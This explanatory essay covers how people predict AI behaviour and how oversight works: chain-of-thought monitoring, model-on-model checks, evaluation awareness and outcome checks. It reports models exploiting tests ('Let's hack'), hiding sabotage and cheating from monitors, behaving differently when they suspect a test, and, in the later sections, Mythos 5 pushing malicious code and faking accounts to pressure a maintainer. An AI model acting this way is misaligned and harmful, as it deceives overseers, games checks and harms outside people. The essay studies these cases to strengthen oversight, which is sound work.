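Here $M$ is people's average choice, $b$ is the gap between the AI model's average choice and $M$, and $a$ is the predictor's own choice. The number $r$ is the share of the gap that people anticipate, and $\rho$ is how strongly they project their own choice onto the model. When the choice was how many of 100 tokens to give away, $r$ was about 0.20 and $\rho$ about 0.35. Someone who would give nothing would therefore predict a gift of about 22 tokens, and someone who would give half would predict about 40, while GPT-4o gave 49. More frequent users of AI projected their own choices about as strongly as other people did and predicted no better.

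The argument from likeness is partly right under this model. Across many people the last term averages to zero, so the average prediction misses by $(1-r)$ times the size of $b$. If people keep projecting in the same way, the average prediction will miss by half as much for an AI model whose choices are half as far from theirs.

A follow-up experiment supports this. Another 300 people predicted what other participants would choose, and projected their own choices about as strongly as the first group had. But their average predictions were far more accurate than the first group's predictions of GPT-4o. They expected people to give away 24 tokens out of 100, and people gave 20, whereas the first group's average prediction for GPT-4o was off by 17 tokens. The experiments took place eight months apart with different participants, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. Because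 the experiments covered only one AI model, they can't show whether people predict models better or worse as the models become more capable.

### Equal success, different style

A test of whether resemblance to people makes a player easier to predict should ideally compare two players who succeed equally often, so that accuracy can't explain the result. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) did this with a computer game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. It used recordings in which a trained AI and a human operator each landed safely 60% of the time. The AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide along the ground into place, while people usually steadied the ship over the centre before landing.

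The participants, 119 students, watched the first half to three quarters of each flight and guessed whether it would succeed. They were right about 68% of the time for the human and 59% for the AI. Always guessing "success" would have scored 60%, so watching the AI fly didn't help them predict the outcome. Knowing who was flying made no difference, which suggests that the style of flight mattered rather than the label. The students believed they had done equally well with both.

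This is good evidence that human-like behaviour can be easier to predict, at least for one small AI in one game, but weaker evidence that people used their own thinking as a guide. Most of the students never landed the ship themselves, and those who landed it more often were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate. The students may have thought that a ship hovering over the target looked safer than one skidding along outside it. They also got no feedback, which might have taught them within a few rounds to recognize when a skid would end well.

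### When a system only seems human

Projection leads to wrong predictions when a system looks more like a person than it is. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for adults recruited online, but it failed on problems that people found easy about as often as on those they found hard. People who had to predict its results still expected it to do worse on the problems people found harder, though this effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's results.

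In a second experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI, and saw the result each time. Humans got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of each right, so the best policy was to give easy problems to humans and hard ones to the AI. The AI had a name and typed out its replies like a person for half of the participants, and was a neutral "black box" for the rest.

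The two versions performed identically, but 73% of the black-box group ended up with the best policy, compared with 55% of the human-like group. More of the human-like group gave the AI everything (34%, compared with 15%), apparently reasoning that anyone who can do hard problems can do easy ones. The groups were small, and the researchers had chosen problems on which projection would fail, so the effect could be much smaller elsewhere. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people similarly expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

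Projection can also make people too pessimistic. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. In some, the chatbot had misread the question as a person might, for example by explaining where to install a car seat when asked which one to buy. In others, it had misread the question in a way no person would. Parents rated both kinds equally useless, but only 39% of those who saw the stranger mistakes then chose a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful.

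### Human mistakes in abler models

Projecting onto larger models can help people predict them only if those models behave more like people. The evidence on inner representations was mixed, but someone predicting a model usually sees only its behaviour, so similar behaviour matters more here.

Logical mistakes offer some support for the first premise. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives this example. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? It doesn't, because Sally could have a king in the second case too, but about 60% of people say yes. The *erotetic theory* of reasoning ("erotetic" means "to do with questions") explains why. According to *Humans in Humans Out* (2023), people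 treat the first statement as a question about which situation they are in, and the next as the strongest possible answer to it. Sally's king matches the first situation, so they conclude they are in that one and overlook the second.

Richardson and colleagues used software based on this theory to generate 383 problems, each with a wrong answer that the theory expects people to give. They put the problems to 38 language models and calculated

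$$\text{fallacy rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that the theory predicts}}{\text{all wrong answers}}.$$

The rate tended to be higher for models with better scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. The rank correlation was modest (0.36), and many weaker models had higher rates than stronger ones. The share of correct answers showed no such trend. It averaged 41%, and the best model reached 92%.

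A higher rate of fallacies among a model's mistakes may make its answers only modestly easier to predict. Suppose two models each get 60 out of 100 problems wrong, and the predicted fallacy accounts for 15 of the weaker model's mistakes and 24 of the stronger model's. Someone who always predicts the fallacy will do better on the stronger model but still be wrong about 76 of its 100 answers. Even this improvement is uncertain in the real data, because the researchers found no significant link between capability and fallacies as a share of *all* answers.

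Who is predicting also matters. A person who falls for the card puzzle will predict that the model answers "yes". They may well succeed at forward simulation, but they will fail at success prediction because they will also believe that "yes" is correct. A person who sees through the puzzle will probably expect the model to see through it too, and get both predictions wrong. Only someone who knows the fallacy and knows that the model is prone to it would get both right. Even they would have to consider the wording, because reversing the order of the statements turned between 20% and 88% of a model's fallacies into correct answers.

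Richardson and colleagues compared the models with a theory of human reasoning, not with people answering the same 383 problems. The newest models they tested were from early 2025 and could do little reasoning before answering, so today's models may do much better and leave fewer mistakes to predict.

### Post-training and likeness

A much larger comparison suggests the opposite for the models that companies release. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. They gave each language model the transcript up to the point where a person had to respond, then measured the surprisal of the person's actual response, as in the reading experiments. A lower average surprisal means the model matches human behavior more closely.

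Post-training made models match people less closely in almost every comparison, across three model families and all the sizes tested. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning. By the usual convention even 0.2 is a small effect, but the gap has been growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.13 in the third and 0.16 in version 3.5. Over the same period the base models, which have had no post-training, matched people increasingly well. The closest match came from a 72-billion-parameter base model.

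The first premise therefore seems true of base models, which few people use, and increasingly untrue of the assistants built from them. This could change, since further training on human responses from some of the experiments made one model match people better on experiments not included in its training.

Losing this kind of likeness doesn't necessarily make a model harder to predict. Binz and colleagues measured how well models predict people, and how well people predict models may depend on quite different things. Post-training reduced this likeness most on language and reasoning tasks. The researchers suggest that on reasoning tasks post-training replaces human biases with correct answers, and a correct answer is easy to predict for anyone who can work it out.

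### Unlike people but easy to predict

A model that always adds correctly is unlike a person, who makes mistakes and gets tired. But anyone with a calculator can predict that it will answer 7,683 when asked to add 4,718 and 2,965. They only need a rule that fits the model and a way to apply it, and don't have to imagine how the model thinks.

Memory is a real example. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine language models, ranging from models with 8 billion parameters to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People repeated about seven digits on average, while every model repeated twenty, the most the test included. Models of all sizes also scored close to the maximum on the other tests, and telling them to imitate a person with a limited memory made little difference on most tests. Someone who expects these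 models to forget as people do will therefore be wrong nearly every time, but could be right nearly every time by assuming that the models remember everything in a short text.

Sometimes people can discover the rule a model follows only by watching it. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions and tried to find its recipe. Nobody set a target or paid extra for learning more recipes. People explored gradually and in different ways. Most of the models either found one recipe that worked and kept repeating it or did surprisingly badly.

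A person who expected human curiosity from these models would have predicted them poorly. But each model behaved much the same way in all of its 50 runs, so someone who had watched one run would have had a good idea of the next. That knowledge wouldn't have carried over to the other models, which had distinct habits of their own. (GPT-5 was on its lowest reasoning setting in the main test, but letting models reason step by step helped only a little.)

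### Like people but hard to predict

Individual people are often hard to predict, so a model that behaves like them can be too. In the first experiment by He and colleagues, 57% of participants cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who knew only this figure could do no better than guess "cooperate" for each participant and be right 57% of the time. The same would be true of a model that imitated a randomly chosen participant on each run. GPT-4o cooperated only 10% of the time, so someone who knew its rate could guess "defect" and be right 90% of the time.

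In principle, GPT-4o was thus easier to predict than a person. The participants didn't know this, and on average put its chance of cooperating at 51%. If it had behaved more like a person, their forecast of its average cooperation rate would have been more accurate, but the best score anyone could reach in predicting a single choice would have been lower.

Knowing some facts about a person doesn't necessarily make their responses easier to predict. Binz and colleagues gave their models participants' age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire results, where available, and the models' predictions of individual responses hardly changed. Friends and relatives can often predict a person better, but they have had years of practice with that person, which is a different advantage from having a similar mind.

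### What people expect and what people do

A model can also match how people expect a mind to behave without matching how people actually behave. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict which of two gambles a person would take in almost 10,000 problems that people had already answered. Given a choice between a certain $40 and an even chance of $100, a person who maximizes average winnings would take the chance, which is worth $50 on average, but many people would prefer the $40.

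When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it almost always predicted that people would choose the option with the higher average. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices and 0.90 for GPT-4o's own choices. For the predictions of Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, the correlation was 0.57, so the more capable model predicted more rational choices than the weaker one did.

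The second task was the reverse, inferring people's preferences from their choices. People in an earlier study had seen 47 choices between bundles of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. Choosing it over two other sweets together, for example, is stronger evidence than choosing it over one. People's rankings almost exactly matched those that follow from assuming the chooser is perfectly rational. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with people's, compared with 0.66 for Llama-3-8B's.

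People assume that others are more rational than they really are, and the stronger model came closer to matching that assumption. If people expect the same of AI, they might find a rational model easier to predict than one that accurately copied human choices. That would be a serious problem for the argument that resemblance to people makes models easier to predict, because capability could then improve predictions by making models less like people.

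People may not expect this of AI, though. Both bets in the table above return more than the stake on average (1.05 and 1.25 tokens for each token bet), so a player who maximized average winnings would bet everything. People predicted that GPT-4o would bet only 36 of 100 tokens and 97 of 200. They seem to assume rationality when they interpret a choice somebody has already made, but not necessarily when they forecast one.

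In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o had to answer immediately, and it didn't bet everything either. Liu and colleagues found that the correlation between its predictions and the rational rule was 0.94 when it reasoned first but 0.28 when it answered immediately. The same model can therefore seem careful or erratic depending on whether it reasons first, and a person who has seen only one of these behaviors would predict the other badly.

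### Where likeness misleads

Resemblance is most useful to people who have no experience with a model, because it gives them a reasonable first guess. It matters less once they have seen enough of the model's answers to learn its habits, even strange ones.

People usually see a model's resemblance to them on familiar questions and then rely on it for unfamiliar ones. This is dangerous because a model that judges only common questions as people do looks the same on those questions as a model that judges every question that way. If people also project more onto whatever seems similar to them, each ordinary answer may make them more confident about how the model will judge unusual questions.

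He et al. prove that a model that comes closer to what people want can leave them worse off. This can happen when people anticipate only part of the model's error and so rely on it too soon. Suppose someone has to decide how much to donate to a charity they don't have time to research. Their usual rule of thumb misses the ideal amount by $10. An AI would miss it by $21, but they anticipate only half of that error, so they expect it to miss by $10.50 and stick with their rule. A newer AI would miss by only $19. They expect it to miss by $9.50, let it decide, and end up $19 off instead of $10.

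## What this means for human oversight

Overseeing an AI system means watching what it does and correcting or stopping it when necessary. Different parts of the job need different predictions. For example, before a bank approves a language model to assess loan applications, it has to judge which kinds of application the model will get wrong and how often, which is success prediction. When a rejected applicant complains, an employee has to find out why the application was rejected. For as long as the system runs, somebody has to be confident that it will never do certain things, such as send customers' records to an outsider.

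The bank doesn't need to foresee each decision, because if it could, it wouldn't need the model. Worse forward simulation would therefore do little damage by itself. Worse success prediction would lead the bank to use the model on applications it handles badly. Employees would then have to catch the errors, and Zhou and colleagues found that people often accept wrong answers. If employees could no longer identify the model's reasons, they could still count its mistakes but might not notice that it was rejecting people because of where they lived.

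Whether a model will stay within its limits is hardest to establish from experience, because a single breach can do more harm than thousands of bad decisions. If a tester sees no breach in $n$ independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). Showing that a model breaches a limit less than once in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a breach, and those runs have to resemble real use.

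### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Under the current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", detect "unexpected performance", interpret the output, and override or stop the system. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Overseers can't detect unexpected performance unless they have some expectation of how well the system will perform, so the article presupposes some success prediction. It doesn't require anyone to predict individual decisions.

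These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the law's Annex III, such as credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate. Legislators postponed the dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so it is still unclear how well an overseer has to understand a system. A page of accuracy figures might be enough, or the bank might have to test whether its employees can tell which applications the model gets wrong.

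### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An overseer who can't predict a model could read this text and intervene in time. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the text might be informative. A transformer passes each word through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To do further work on an intermediate result, the model has to write something down and read it back, as a person does in long division. A calculation with enough successive steps must therefore leave traces in the text. People can usually understand these traces because the model learned to write from human language.

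On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning even though it doesn't need to. This reasoning has still been useful for oversight, since some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their tests. But training could stop models from writing it out, whereas on harder tasks their architecture makes writing necessary.

More capable models need to write out less of their working. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In one AISI measurement, described by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best among the models tested was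 about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the properties weakened faster than they had expected.

This evidence of a loss as models grow more capable is more direct than what most of the prediction experiments provide, but it comes from mathematics and concerns what overseers can read rather than how well they predict. A harmful plan that takes many steps and has to adapt to events may still need far more reasoning than a model can do without writing it down, but fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models improve.

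Developers can also lose readable reasoning by accident. Korbak and colleagues warn that if a model is rewarded only for correct answers, its reasoning may drift away from ordinary language. If developers reward reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts without changing its behaviour. New architectures might let models do long calculations without any text. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring reasoning only in addition to other safety methods, and warn that innocent-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety.

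The explanation a model gives its user is an even poorer guide. Mayne and colleagues found that ordinary explanations sometimes mislead every predictor who reads them. AISI studied a more serious case, in which models continued sabotage already under way in their record. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reasoned about the sabotage but presented its work as benign in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Claude models. AISI doesn't know what caused the difference. An overseer who saw only the account written for users would have missed most of these cases.

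### Using other models as overseers

People can't read everything models write. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for cases of unauthorised access to real computer systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each flagged record would have needed roughly eighty years of full-time work.

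A model may predict another model's behaviour better than a person can, but it can overlook that model's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that models acting as judges favour answers from models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models grow more capable.

Suppose two models answer the same yes/no questions, each is wrong on a fraction $q$ of them, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. They are both wrong on a fraction

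$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q).$$

If the second model checks the first by answering each question itself and flagging any disagreement, these are the errors it misses. The table gives an invented example.

| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's error rate | 20% | 4% |
| Correlation between their errors | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Questions both get wrong | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| First model's errors that the second catches | 64% | 19% |

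Fewer errors get past the stronger pair, so a user is better off with it. But the check has become much less useful, and an organisation that still expects it to catch two thirds of errors will greatly overestimate it.

Overseers can reduce this problem by giving the second model a job that doesn't require solving the original task. For example, it can check a log for a forbidden action. It can also be trained on the first model's graded answers to predict whether that model's later answers will be correct, like the predictor Zhou and colleagues built from their scales of difficulty, but someone has to know the right answers to grade the training data.

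### Training models to be easier to read

Developers could instead train a model so that its reasoning reveals more. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt using school mathematics problems. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to check. The researchers then also rewarded it for solutions that a much smaller model could verify, while a "sneaky" version of the model learned to write convincing wrong ones. People became better at checking the honest solutions, but the model gained less accuracy than it would have from training for correctness alone, a shortfall the researchers called a "legibility tax".

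More recent work suggests that the tax needn't fall on accuracy. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, had a model write several chains of thought for the same question. They then rewarded each chain according to how much it revealed about the output that followed it:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{L}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{own}}}{p_{\text{average}}}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the output, $p_{\text{own}}$ is the probability the model gives that output after the chain of thought that led to it, and $p_{\text{average}}$ is the output's average probability across all the chains. Suppose the output is the single word "yes", with a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If "yes" had a probability of 0.8 after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because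 reading the reasoning wouldn't help predict the answer. The training concentrated on the least informative chains. It also penalised changes in which output follows from a given chain, to discourage the model from developing a private code.

In one experiment, monitors read a harmful request and the beginning of a small model's reasoning, then predicted whether the model's response would be safe. The stronger monitor's accuracy rose from 64–68% to 70–75% across three sets of requests, where guessing would score 50%. Rewarding the model only for reasoning longer didn't produce this gain.

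In a harder case, the researchers had trained a model to write programs that passed the tests it could see but didn't really work, and to hide this from a monitor. After the new training, the model cheated much less often, and the monitor caught 37% of the cheats, up from 1.4%, with few extra false alarms. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats.

The main drawback was longer reasoning. Anwar and colleagues first trained a 120-billion-parameter model to reason briefly, which made its reasoning less complete and less clear. On graduate-level science questions, their method then recovered 56% of the lost completeness and clarity while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. Accuracy on two other sets of questions stayed the same or improved. However, another model graded the reasoning, and all the monitors were models too, so nobody has shown that people predict the retrained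 models better. It is also unknown whether the benefit survives further training.

### Models that recognise a test

What an overseer learns from testing a model is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test, and a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave differently. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* describes this situation mathematically, as one in which perfect predictions of an agent's behaviour in familiar conditions leave its behaviour in new ones undetermined.

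Newer models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Anthropic's own assessment, from November 2026, used a stricter measure, which counts a record only if the model's internal activity links the suspicion to a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of records for Mythos 5.2 met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

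The suspicion of being tested also seems to be more common in tests than in real work. The blog post *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 showed unspoken signs of this suspicion in 16% of safety tests but in less than 1% of normal use.

Suppose a model passes 1,000 safety tests without a breach. By the rule given earlier, its true breach rate is probably below 0.3%. But if it suspected a test in 960 of them, and in the worst case always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves unobserved. Forty tests without a breach are compatible with a breach rate as high as about 7%.

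A model might behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, so the worst case may be far from the truth. Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so outsiders can't work out how much to discount the good results. Overseers need tests that models can't distinguish from real work, or records of real work, since more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

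### An attack that the testers did not intend

In July 2026, AISI discovered that models had acted against real people during its tests of their hacking ability. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs. According to AISI (2026), in the most serious case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

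*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Someone who had asked it that question in advance, and assumed it would therefore not attack, would have predicted its behaviour wrongly. Models from other companies gave similar results.

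The incident shows that specialists who were looking for dangerous abilities can fail to anticipate how a model will use them. It also shows why wrong predictions matter more with more capable models, since a much weaker model could hardly have carried out such a plan. It can't show that people are getting worse at predicting models, because nobody recorded forecasts before the 43 runs, so there is no error rate to compare with an earlier model's. More reports of such incidents could also mean that models now have more access and that companies search their records more thoroughly.

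XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The improvement will probably carry over to real use if it came from training, but may not if it came from awareness of being tested. Because of this uncertainty, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

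### Checking outcomes instead

Some people think oversight shouldn't depend on prediction at all. A company can judge a program by whether it runs, and keep a model away from anything it could damage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release remains necessary but can't be the main means of control. Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour only during monitored use inside the company. The institute would put more weight on gradual release, live monitoring and incident handling. Similarly, AISI says its own tests must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

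Checking each result is the right approach wherever people can do it easily before acting on the result. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires such a check when a system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data such as their face. Nobody may act on the match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Those two people don't need to know how the system works or when it fails.

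Outcome checks work less well when a bad result looks like a good one. Anwar and colleagues' cheating model wrote programs that passed every test it could see, so anyone who checked only those tests would have approved them. Checking the outcome can also miss how the model pursued it. One of AISI's hacking tests was impossible to solve because of a configuration error, and a model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. The score alone would have shown only a failed task. AISI found out because the attempt set off a security alert.

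Checks can also come too late. One of the four incidents that Anthropic found in its records happened in January 2026, but the company didn't discover it until August. An earlier search by an AI agent had missed the relevant records. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what models can do. After seven months, a bank can still reconsider a loan it wrongly rejected, but it can't take back customer data that has leaked.

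Limits on what a model can do avoid some of these problems, because they work even when nobody foresees or notices the attempt. But to choose the limits, people have to predict which kinds of action are possible and harmful. AISI gave its models internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. After the incident, AISI tightened that access and began to monitor tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). To have done this earlier, AISI needed to predict only that a model with an open connection might use it on somebody outside the test, and not the fake accounts specifically.
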